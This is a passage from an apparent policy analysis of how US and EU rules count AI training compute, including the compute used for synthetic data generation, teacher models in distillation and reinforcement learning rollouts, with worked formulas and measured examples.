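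The bureau distinguished generating data from collecting it and gave synthetic data its own rule. A developer first works out what share of the training operations involves unpublished text from a single generating model, counting different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions as the same model. If the share is above 10%, the developer adds the operations used to generate the text. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer adds the operations used to train that model.

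In the example, synthetic text makes up 5 trillion of the 28 trillion tokens, or about 18%. Both steps apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would have assigned the 500-billion-parameter model 3.44 × 10^26 operations. Small changes to the facts give very different totals:

| Version of the example | Operations counted |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic text and larger model both unpublished | 3.44 × 10^26 |
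| Developer publishes the larger model's weights | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Developer publishes the synthetic text | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Only 2.5 trillion tokens are synthetic | 8.4 × 10^25 |

In the last version the synthetic share is about 9%, so none of the upstream compute counts. If the developer used half a trillion more synthetic tokens, for a total of 3 trillion, the share would be nearly 11% and the model's reported compute would roughly quadruple to about 3.4 × 10^26.

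The 10% limit would have spared developers from tracing every piece of machine-written text in their data, and some such limit is probably unavoidable. But once the share passed 10%, the generating model's entire training compute would have been added, causing a sudden jump in the total. A developer near the limit would have had a strong reason to use slightly less synthetic text, or to generate it with several unrelated models.

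It isn't clear whether a developer could stay under the 10% limit by dividing data generation among several models. Suppose two unrelated models with unpublished weights each produce 9% of the training text. Each is below the limit for a single model. But the bureau added that if "multiple models" generated the data for more than 10% of the training operations, the developer should count only the training compute of the model that used the most. That could mean the two shares add up to 18% and exceed the limit. It could also mean only that a developer with several generators, each above 10%, doesn't have to count the training compute of all of them.

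The bureau did not divide a shared generating model's compute among the models that learn from it. If the developer trained five models on the same synthetic text, each model's total would include the full 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The bureau prohibited counting an operation twice only within one model's total. In its example, model A helps to train B and C, which both help to train D. The developer adds A's training compute to D's total once, so the count can go back more than one generation.

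It is less certain whether discarded samples count. The bureau counted the operations used "to generate the data", apparently meaning the data on which the model trains. Samples that a developer generates and then filters out may therefore not count, though they do in the EU. The bureau also did not mention distillation by name. Text written by a teacher fits the rule easily, but a teacher that only supplies probabilities for ordinary text is less obviously a "data-generation model".

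The bureau counted a base checkpoint's original pre-training but made an exception for models that start from published weights. The weights of these new models remain uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever is higher. The bureau did not make clear whether the 25% refers to the original model's training or to the combined total. If it refers to the original, a company could add up to 5 × 10^25 operations to a published model that took 2 × 10^26. For a published model that took 8 × 10^25, the limit would be 2.5 × 10^25, because 25% of the original training is only 2 × 10^25.

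A related condition for approved data-centre operators supports that interpretation. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), they could fine-tune a controlled model in countries where they could not train one, if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of "the training operations of the original AI model".

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the US Government Accountability Office found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule legally remained in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. The department acknowledged that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

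The status of model weights was particularly unclear. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the bureau had not specifically addressed them when it announced the rescission. After GAO's decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned that companies still had to consider their exposure, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute. In practice, though, no company is currently counting its operations for a regulator under this rule.

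The rule could still come up in California's review, since the Department of Technology must take federal regulations into account. One argument for adopting the bureau's method would be that it is the only detailed federal definition of training operations. That argument is not very strong, because the bureau wrote the method for export licences and the federal government has since called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

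### Bills before Congress

The federal government currently relies on voluntary reviews of new frontier models, under an executive order that Trump signed in 2026. Days later, CQ-Roll Call's Mollenkamp reported, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft's definition of a frontier model largely followed the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

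The same two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". The summary does not mention synthetic data, distillation or teacher models. It counts an earlier model's training only if that was the "original training run" of the model the developer later modified.

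That wording leaves much the same gap as SB 53, and it may exclude more of the later training. SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, while under the federal summary a developer would first have to decide whether either one was a substantial modification. A long reinforcement learning stage that greatly improves a model should qualify, but a series of small updates might not, even if they used a lot of compute in total.

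LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) discusses a revised version alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. If Congress passed a definition like the one in the July summary, California's Department of Technology would have to consider aligning SB 53 with it, and both laws could then leave synthetic data unmentioned.

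### The rules compared

In the table, "counted" means the upstream compute goes into the new model's total. The base-checkpoint column covers cases where the same developer trained the earlier model and is now training it further. The synthetic-data entry covers text that a developer generates before the final run.

| Rule | Status | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher | Training the base checkpoint |
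| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, 10^23 threshold | In force | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| EU, 10^25 threshold | In force | Counted, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not counted | Counted |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Unstated | Unstated | Counted |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Commerce reporting proposal, 2024 | Not final when the order ended | Not counted | Not counted, but reportable as its own run above 10^26 | Unstated |
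| AI Diffusion rule | On the books in May 2026, not enforced | Counted if unpublished and above the 10% limit | Counted if the teacher wrote such data and its weights are unpublished | Counted, with an exception for published weights |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 summary | Bill | Unstated | Unstated | Counted if the new training is a substantial modification |

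## Synthetic data generation

Among the rules that regulators now enforce, only the EU's higher threshold expressly counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. How much this compute adds to a model's total depends mostly on the size of the model that generates the text and how much of the text the developer discards.

### How developers make a synthetic corpus

In a common method called rephrasing, the developer selects existing documents, usually web pages, and gives them with a prompt to a model called the generator, which writes new text from them. The developer then mixes this output with ordinary web text and trains a new model on the mixture. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares many versions of this method. With one prompt, the generator turns each page into a mathematical word problem with a step-by-step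 solution. With others, it writes a table, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions. By default, the training mixture in these experiments is half generated text and half ordinary web text.

Most developers also filter the output. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes producing training data for coding agents, models that edit software by using tools. The generator changes code and writes a description of the change, then tries to make the same change from the description alone. The researchers compare the two versions line by line and use the overlap to select training examples. One example can therefore require generating two long attempts and a description.

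Other developers train models specifically to generate data. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the AI company PleIAs and several universities describe SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned one model to write questions about a passage and another to answer them with written-out reasoning, then produced about 100 variations on each passage.

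Synthetic data generation sometimes continues after training starts. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) train a model until it stops improving, adjust the generators to produce more of what the model has not yet learned, and resume training on the new text. They repeat this about three times. A developer using their method would have to forecast some of the generation compute before the run, as it already does for reinforcement learning.

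### What generation costs

A generator needs one forward pass for every token it writes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter. If it has G parameters and writes T tokens, then

generation = 2 × G × T.

T includes text that the developer later discards. If the developer keeps K tokens, and these are a fraction f of everything the generator wrote, then T = K / f and

generation = 2 × G × K / f.

Training a model with P parameters once on the kept tokens takes 6 × P × K. Dividing the first cost by the second removes K:

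generation / training = G / (3 × f × P).

Generation takes more compute than training once on the kept text whenever G is greater than 3 × f × P. The generator must be more than three times the size of the new model if the developer keeps all the text, but only about a third of its size if the developer keeps a tenth. The table shows generation compute as a multiple of that training compute.

| Size of generator relative to new model | All text kept | Half kept | A tenth kept |
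| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Three times | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ten times | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |

For example, suppose a 70-billion-parameter generator writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the best trillion.

Generation: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

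Generation takes 29 times as much compute as training. If the developer had kept all the generated text and needed only a trillion tokens from the generator, generation would have taken about three times as much compute as training.

If a developer generates synthetic text once and trains on it E times, the ratio of generation compute to training compute falls to G / (3 × f × E × P).

A generator that rephrases a web page must first process the page, which takes as much compute per token as writing the new text. If the source is as long as the new text, processing it doubles the compute used for generation. The instructions at the start of every prompt add less, because the developer can process them once and reuse the result. The EU guidelines refer to the forward passes "used to generate the data", which seems to include those for reading the source.

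Filtering adds 2 FLOP per token for every parameter of the model that scores the text. A 1-billion-parameter classifier adds only 1.4% to the compute needed to generate the text with a 70-billion-parameter model. If the generator scores its own output, it has to process all of the text again, which doubles the compute. The EU guidelines don't mention scoring synthetic data, but the Commission's general rule probably covers it, since choosing better text improves the model.

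### Measured cases

Microsoft's phi-4 is the best-known example. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja et al., 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with synthetic data throughout. Epoch AI, which attributed the data to OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated that generating it used about 25% as much compute as pre-training. That share is surprisingly low for such a large generator and such a small model, mainly because pre-training reused the generated text. Synthetic text made up 40% of the roughly 10 trillion pre-training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%, but together they contained only about 580 billion distinct tokens. Pre-training made nearly 14 passes over the synthetic text and about five over the rewritten pages.

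Pre-training took about 6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so a quarter of that is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training once on the 580 billion tokens would have taken 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used to generate them. With the repeats, training on them took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the generation compute.

Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for 580 billion tokens implies a generator that uses about 180 billion parameters per token, if Microsoft discarded no generated text and the prompts were short. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. If the model used 50 billion parameters per token, generation would have taken about 7% of pre-training compute instead of 25%.

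PleIAs had better records for SYNTH, covering every computing job connected with the project, including development. These jobs used 16,044 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, of which generation took 10,804 and training 4,936. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours, or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 20% of their peak speed.

The 20% is an assumption, because PleIAs did not track utilisation for every job. The formula offers a rough check. At 12 billion parameters, the size of the model that PleIAs fine-tuned to write questions, writing 80 billion tokens takes

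2 × (12 × 10^9) × (80 × 10^9) = 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is less than half the hardware estimate. Reading the source passages probably explains part of the difference, and discarded text could explain more. Actual utilisation may also have been below 20%. Generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does, because a model generates tokens one after another. A provider that applies its training utilisation to generation jobs will therefore tend to overstate their compute.

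PleIAs left out 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers it used to train the generators. This omission makes little difference here because the calls produced only 133 million tokens. Even if Gemini used a trillion parameters per token, generating them would have taken about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 6% of the estimate for the corpus.

PleIAs also trained three models of the same design, each with about 600 million parameters, on different data. To make the comparison fair, it gave the two models trained on human text some extra training in answering questions. It counted a quarter of the compute used to generate the final corpus toward the SYNTH model, because it had trained four models on that corpus.

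| Training data | Training, GPU-hours | Generation, GPU-hours | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SYNTH | 843 | 1,536 | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| English Wikipedia | about 945 | 0 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDF documents | about 1,019 | 0 | 25.1% | 13.5% |

If only training is counted, the SYNTH model used the least compute of the three, although it scored at least 16 points higher on the multiple-choice tests. Some of the gap may come from format, because SYNTH contains multiple-choice questions and written reasoning. But format probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the gap supports the EU's decision to treat generation as contributing to capabilities.

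Yu and Xiong measured how the extra compute changes with the size of the new model. For a 400-million-parameter model, their method took 13.6 H100-hours in total, about 5 times the 2.7 needed to repeat the original text. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it took 49.0 hours, about 2.6 times the 19.2 needed for repetition. The method also trains the generators, so not all of the extra time is generation, but the falling ratio fits the formula. Both experiments used generators of about a billion parameters, and as P grows while G stays the same, generation becomes a smaller part of the total.

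### More compute does not always mean better data

Niklaus and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens from generators of different sizes and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The average was 15.31 with text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.76 with text from a 27-billion-parameter generator. The best web dataset they tested, with no synthetic text, gave 13.77. They repeated the comparison with models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, and the 1-billion and 27-billion generators again gave nearly equal scores.

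The larger generator uses 27 times as much compute per token under the formula. The EU's method would therefore add 27 times as much generation compute to the model trained on the larger generator's slightly worse data.

This result probably holds best for rephrasing, where the facts come from the source and the generator only has to present them clearly. Even there, Niklaus and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one on a complicated prompt that asks the generator to plan before rewriting. The generator's ability matters much more when it has to solve problems. Shen and colleagues describe a student trained on a teacher's solutions as largely limited by what the teacher can do. A developer making advanced mathematics or programming data therefore has a good reason to pay for a large generator.

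Niklaus and colleagues used their findings and a 1.7-billion-parameter generator to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. Generating the tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if reading the source pages doubled that, the total would be 0.03% of the EU's higher threshold.

### Estimates for larger models

Figures for the largest models are much less precise. Niklaus and colleagues note that several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Suppose a developer wants 500 billion tokens from a generator that uses 400 billion parameters per token. Generating them takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the EU's higher threshold. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated tokens, getting 500 billion takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the threshold. An outsider who knows the size of the dataset but not the share kept could misjudge the compute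 by a factor of ten.

OpenAI's compute spending could include a large amount of synthetic data generation. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest covered scaling experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and other work, and Epoch AI did not divide it further. If a tenth of the rest went to synthetic data, OpenAI would have spent about $450 million on it, nearly as much as on the final runs.

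Published training totals usually can't settle the question. Epoch AI's estimates of a model's compute include pre-training and post-training but leave out synthetic data generation, so they may be lower than the EU's cumulative total for the same model.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports the training compute that the developer calculated to classify its model under the EU rules. The total was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, covering pre-training, long-context training, mid-training and post-training. The developer did not list data generation as a phase. This is consistent with the guidelines, because the developer of a model this size only has to compare its direct training compute with the lower threshold. Smaller developers therefore have little reason to publish how much compute they use to generate synthetic data.

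### Private and public data

The formula divides by f, the fraction of samples kept, because the European Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate discarded samples when the synthetic data is not publicly accessible. Without that rule, a developer that kept one sample in ten would report only a tenth of the generation compute.

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data "since it may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This is a good reason to exempt text that a developer collects from the web. The web now contains a great deal of machine-written text, most of it unlabelled, so a developer usually can't tell which pages a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them or how many drafts someone discarded.

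The reason is weaker for datasets such as FinePhrase and SYNTH, whose publishers label them as synthetic and describe how they made them. A developer who downloads one knows it is synthetic and could estimate the compute used to generate it. But the estimate would rely on someone else's records, and a rule that counted only well-documented datasets would penalise publishers for being open.

The reason does not apply to a developer that publishes its own corpus, because that developer ran the generator and knows which text is synthetic. But the exemption covers any publicly accessible synthetic data, whoever generated it. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example passes the threshold, at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, because of 3 trillion unpublished tokens. By publishing those tokens, the developer would reduce the total to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

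A developer might not have to publish the discarded text to exclude the compute used to generate it. The Commission counts discarded samples when the model "is trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible". If the developer in the Commission's example publishes the 10 samples it selected from 100, the model's synthetic training data becomes publicly accessible, so the compute used to generate the other 90 seems not to count either. A developer with a very selective filter could exclude a large amount of compute by publishing a fairly small dataset.

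Few leading developers would want to publish their synthetic data to qualify for the exemption, because competitors could train on it too. The exemption would be most attractive to a company just over the threshold or one that already publishes its datasets. There may be good policy reasons to reward publication, since outsiders can inspect the data and other developers don't have to use compute to generate it again, but the Commission does not give those reasons. An exemption limited to data that the provider neither generated nor commissioned would better fit the Commission's stated reason.

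The guidelines also do not specify whether a dataset counts as "publicly accessible" if it is behind a registration page, or if the provider plans to publish it after training. The second case is difficult because the provider has to estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run. If it leaves out the compute used to generate a corpus it intends to publish, and later decides not to publish it, its estimate will have been too low.

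### Data from another company's model

Many developers generate data through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model running on the seller's computers. The customer knows how many tokens it bought but often doesn't know how many parameters the model has. The AI Office recognised this problem in its April 2025 draft, as well as a related one: the buyer of a finished dataset may not know how much text the seller rejected. It proposed to accept "reasonable estimates" when precise information was impractical to obtain, as long as providers documented their method.

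The final guidelines do not repeat that passage, but their 30% margin allows for such estimates. They also do not limit the count to data the provider generated itself.

The price of generating synthetic data offers one way to estimate the compute used. Shen and colleagues calculate that an example in SWE-smith, an earlier coding dataset, costs about $0.52 to generate with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Their own project used 40 GPU-days for $2,000, or about $2 per GPU-hour, so $0.52 would buy about 15 minutes of GPU time. An H100 at 20% of its peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP in that time, so 10,000 examples would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower if the seller makes a profit, but it could be higher if the seller has cheaper chips or sells below cost.

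Uncertainty about the generator often has little effect on the total. Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and buys a trillion tokens from a model that might use between 50 billion and 500 billion parameters per token. Generating the tokens took between 1 × 10^23 and 1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is between 8.1 × 10^24 and 9.0 × 10^24. An estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 is well within the 30% margin of either figure.

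With 10 trillion purchased tokens, the total could be from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. The threshold lies within that range, and no single figure is within 30% of both ends. The provider would have to decide which generator size was most likely and record why. A large customer could also ask the seller, as part of the contract, for the compute used, including for rejected text.

Some models write long reasoning before they answer, and the seller may hide it from the customer. Generating that reasoning also takes forward passes, so a provider that counts only the tokens in the answers it received could miss most of the compute. It should use the billed token count instead, if that includes the reasoning.

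### One corpus, several models

PleIAs divided the GPU-hours spent generating the final SYNTH corpus equally among four models, so the 600-million-parameter model's share was 1,536. Without amortisation, the model's share would be 6,145 GPU-hours, more than seven times the 843 used to train it. Also including all the generation work done during development would raise the figure to 10,804. Under the EU's exemption, the figure would be zero because PleIAs is releasing the corpus publicly.

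Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer trains five models on the same private corpus, each model's total should include all the forward passes used to generate the data. The guidelines do not provide for dividing that compute among the models. If a model uses only part of the corpus, its total should presumably include only the compute used to generate that part and the samples discarded in making it.

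The compute for generating SYNTH can also be divided in proportion to the tokens each model trained on, rather than equally. The four PleIAs models trained on very different amounts of SYNTH, from about 50 billion tokens for the largest to 199 billion for one of the smaller ones, including repeats. Under this method, the largest model's share would be about 520 GPU-hours instead of 1,536.

A more serious problem with amortisation is that a model's total would keep changing after its release. As PleIAs points out, the generation share shrinks each time another model uses the corpus. A fifth model would cut each equal share from 1,536 GPU-hours to 1,229 without changing what the first four models can do. A developer whose large model is near a threshold could train a few tiny models on the same corpus just to lower the large model's total.

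Amortising a dataset's generation compute across the models trained on it prevents double counting when adding up a company's or an industry's total compute. Counting the generation compute in full makes more sense for a threshold meant to identify capable models, because a model learns the same things from a dataset whether or not other models train on it.

### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

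In reinforcement learning, a model also generates text and then learns from it. Shen and colleagues define a rollout as one complete attempt by a coding agent at a task, from receiving the problem to submitting a solution. They contrast this with ordinary synthetic data generation, in which a separate teacher model makes the attempts.

In reinforcement learning, the generator and the model being trained are the same size, so G equals P and the ratio becomes 1 / (3 × f). Generation uses a third as much compute as training if the developer trains once on every attempt, and more than three times as much if it trains on only a tenth of them. Many methods also use unsuccessful attempts to make bad answers less likely, so these attempts are not always discarded.

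Coding rollouts take a lot of compute because they are long as well as numerous. One attempt can take 32,000 tokens or more, including files and test results that the model reads. If the software reprocesses the whole history at every step instead of saving its earlier calculations, the compute can be many times higher.

Rollouts are normally private text generated by a model, so the EU's clause on synthetic data is another reason to count them, including rejected attempts, toward the cumulative total. It remains unclear whether they also count as direct training compute, which could matter for a model near the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP of parameter updates and 2 × 10^22 FLOP of rollouts would exceed that threshold only if the rollouts counted.

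The same uncertainty affects the public-data exemption. If rollouts are only synthetic data, a developer could exclude the compute used to generate them from its cumulative total by publishing them. If they contribute directly to parameter updates, that compute counts whether or not the developer publishes them. The second reading is more sensible because the model produces the rollouts as part of its own training and the developer can easily tell them apart from web text.

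Models can also create whole training environments. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, whose developer used models to create the tools, the tasks and the rules for grading them. The new model may never train directly on the text those models generated, but it learns by working in the environments. The Commission's general rule would therefore seem to include the compute used to create them.

### Microsoft's objection to tracking

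Microsoft asked EU policymakers to drop synthetic data from the count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in a large pre-training run. It adds that developers are unlikely to use an entire synthetic dataset, and that it is "technically infeasible to isolate compute used for portions of a dataset". Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the document to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

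The AI Office's April draft already allowed reasonable estimates, so providers would not have needed to measure each portion exactly. The Commission kept synthetic data in the July guidelines but allowed a wider margin of error.

Its rule on discarded samples also removes much of the difficulty Microsoft described. Because discarded text counts, a developer can add up the compute for the whole generation job instead of tracing each document it kept to the job that produced it. If it runs the generator itself, it needs only the model's size and the number of tokens processed, or the number of chip-hours.

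SYNTH shows that a small organisation can do this afterwards from its job records if it makes an assumption about utilisation. It would be harder for a company with hundreds of teams, particularly if one team's dataset passes through several others before part of it reaches a training run. Microsoft's argument is strongest when different models use different parts of a large dataset, because the developer must then decide which discarded samples belong to each part.

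Even then, the difficulty is in allocating the compute, and a developer can estimate that allocation. Elsewhere in the same submission, Microsoft asked the AI Office to let companies rely on "robust estimation methods" for training compute. The same approach would work for synthetic data if developers recorded, for each dataset, the model that generated it, the number of input and output tokens, and the number of tokens kept.

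## Teacher models used in distillation

When a larger teacher model generates private training text for a smaller student model, the EU counts the compute used to generate the text toward the student's training compute, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Training the teacher usually takes much more compute than generating the text. In the example of an 8-billion-parameter student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, generating a trillion tokens took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the teacher took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 45 times as much.

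### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a training text begins "She poured the coffee into a" and the next word is "cup". In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for "cup" and 0 for every other word, whether it is plausible, like "mug", or implausible, like "Tuesday".

In the first form of distillation, the teacher reads the same text and its probabilities become the target. It might give 0.6 to "cup", 0.3 to "mug" and almost nothing to "Tuesday". If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) is the student's, training minimises

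loss = −Σ p(a) log q(a),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With an ordinary target, every term but one is zero, which leaves −log q("cup"). Developers often combine the two losses. This form is also known as logit distillation, after the raw scores (logits) that a model converts into probabilities.

The student's developers need the teacher's probabilities at every position in the text. They can run the teacher while training the student, or run it beforehand and save the results. Saving a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of storage, so Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, kept only the teacher's 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position.

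In the second form, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so it can use a model available only through an API.

### Three costs

Both forms involve training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study mostly by Apple researchers, put all three into one equation. With P for parameters, D for training tokens, and the subscripts s and t for student and teacher, it is

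total ≈ 3F(Pₛ)Dₛ + δ₁F(Pₜ)Dₛ + 3δ₂F(Pₜ)Dₜ.

F(P) is the compute a model with P parameters needs for a forward pass over one token, roughly 2P operations. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact formula because 2P leaves out the operations that grow with text length, which are a significant share of the compute for many of their smaller models.

The first term is the compute used to train the student, about 6PₛDₛ, which is three times the compute of a forward pass over the same tokens. The second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text to get the teacher's output probabilities. The third is the compute used to train the teacher on its own Dₜ tokens.

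The factors δ₁ and δ₂ set how much of the teacher's compute is counted. Setting δ₁ to 0 excludes the compute used to run the teacher, and setting δ₂ to 0 excludes the compute used to train it. Both can also take values between 0 and 1, so a developer with five students could set δ₂ to 1/5 for each. They serve the same purpose as the shares s₁ and s₂ in the general counting equation.

The table applies the four combinations to an 8-billion-parameter student that learns from a 70-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

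| Costs included | δ₁ | δ₂ | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student only | 0 | 0 | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Also running the teacher | 1 | 0 | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Also training the teacher, but not running it | 0 | 1 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 6.7 × 10^24 |

Busbridge and colleagues apply the third combination to a developer that saves the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for so many students that the compute used to produce them is negligible per student.

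Running the teacher takes Pₜ / (3Pₛ) times as much compute as training the student, or nearly three times as much here. Training the teacher takes 3Dₜ / Dₛ times as much compute as running it, or 22.5 times as much here. Running the teacher would take more compute than training it only if the student was trained on more than three times as many tokens as the teacher.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

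Busbridge and colleagues wanted to predict how good a student would be from the compute spent on it and on its teacher. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They measured quality by cross-entropy, the average error in predicting the next token.

To separate the effects of size and data, the experiments varied the students and the teachers one at a time. One set distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, trading student size against training tokens while holding compute fixed. Another set fixed the students and made the same trade for the teachers. The resulting formula predicts a student's cross-entropy to within about 1%.

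Researchers have found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, which measures how well it predicts text. Two teachers that predict text equally well produce equally good students, even if one took far more compute to train. A better teacher usually helps, but beyond some point it becomes too hard for the student to imitate and the student gets worse, an effect called the capacity gap.

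Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on how much of the teacher's compute the total includes. If the total excludes the teacher's compute, distillation produces a better student when the number of tokens is modest. Ordinary training catches up with enough tokens or compute, and it needs more to do so for larger students. If the total includes the teacher's training, the best distilled student is always worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute.

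Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as training more students or serving customers. A developer that has no teacher and wants one good small model would use less compute by training the small model directly.

This also affects how easily a developer could use distillation to stay under a threshold. If a law counts only the student's training, a developer that trains a teacher just to keep one student's total down would use more compute overall than if it had trained an equally good model of that size directly. But most large developers already have a big model and several small ones to train, so they would avoid this extra compute. The experiments also used models much smaller than the largest ones, and a formula that fits a 12-billion-parameter model may not fit one fifty times larger.

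### Energy measurements

Lambert and Luccioni measured the electricity used by each stage of distillation. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a single H100 chip, using a 32-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. They trained each student in three ways: on a dataset's original answers, on the teacher's probabilities, and on answers the teacher generated. They measured quality as the fraction of the teacher's score that the student reached, averaged over five benchmarks.

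| Student | Learned from | Running the teacher, kWh | Training the student, kWh | Total, kWh | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | Original answers | 0 | 6.30 | 7.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 billion | Probabilities | 11.00 | 5.20 | 16.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | Teacher's text | 10.60 | 5.35 | 16.65 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | Original answers | 0 | 18.45 | 19.50 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | Probabilities | 11.00 | 16.35 | 28.40 | 0.78 |
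| 7 billion | Teacher's text | 10.60 | 16.60 | 28.25 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | Original answers | 0 | 33.15 | 34.60 | 0.99 |
| 13 billion | Probabilities | 11.00 | 30.05 | 42.50 | 0.82 |
| 13 billion | Teacher's text | 10.60 | 28.65 | 40.70 | 0.85 |

The totals also include data preparation and evaluation. For the smallest student, distillation took about 2.4 times as much energy as ordinary fine-tuning, and running the teacher accounted for nearly two-thirds of the distillation energy. For the largest student, the teacher's share was about a quarter.

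Training the student took less energy with a teacher than without one, because the student stopped improving sooner. A developer that reuses the teacher's output can therefore recover the cost of producing it. The number of training runs needed to break even is

N = energy to run the teacher / energy saved per student run.

For the 1-billion-parameter student learning from probabilities, the number of runs is 11.00 / (6.30 − 5.20) = 10. For the 13-billion-parameter student, it is about four when learning from probabilities and between two and three when learning from text.

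Sharing the teacher's output across more runs can make distillation break even on energy, but it doesn't improve the students' scores. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the distilled students scored well below those trained on the original answers, which may have been better than the teacher's. The mathematics dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, contains solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, so the "ordinary" runs also had a teacher, and the table leaves out its energy.

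The figures also leave out the compute used to train the 32-billion-parameter teacher. Training a model that size on just one trillion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The whole study used about 2,000 H100-hours, which is at most 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming peak speed.

### The EU's exclusion for parent models

The European Commission calls the teacher a parent model. Providers need not count the compute used to train it, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

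The teacher and the base checkpoint can be the same model. For example, a developer might save a checkpoint, run it on new text and continue training the same weights on the probabilities it outputs. The provider would presumably count the checkpoint's training only once, as with a model that grades its own attempts.

The exclusion covers the compute used to train the teacher model, but not the compute used to generate private text with it. It's less clear whether running the teacher counts toward training compute when it only supplies probabilities for existing text, since the guidelines refer to forward passes "used to generate the data" and no new text is generated.

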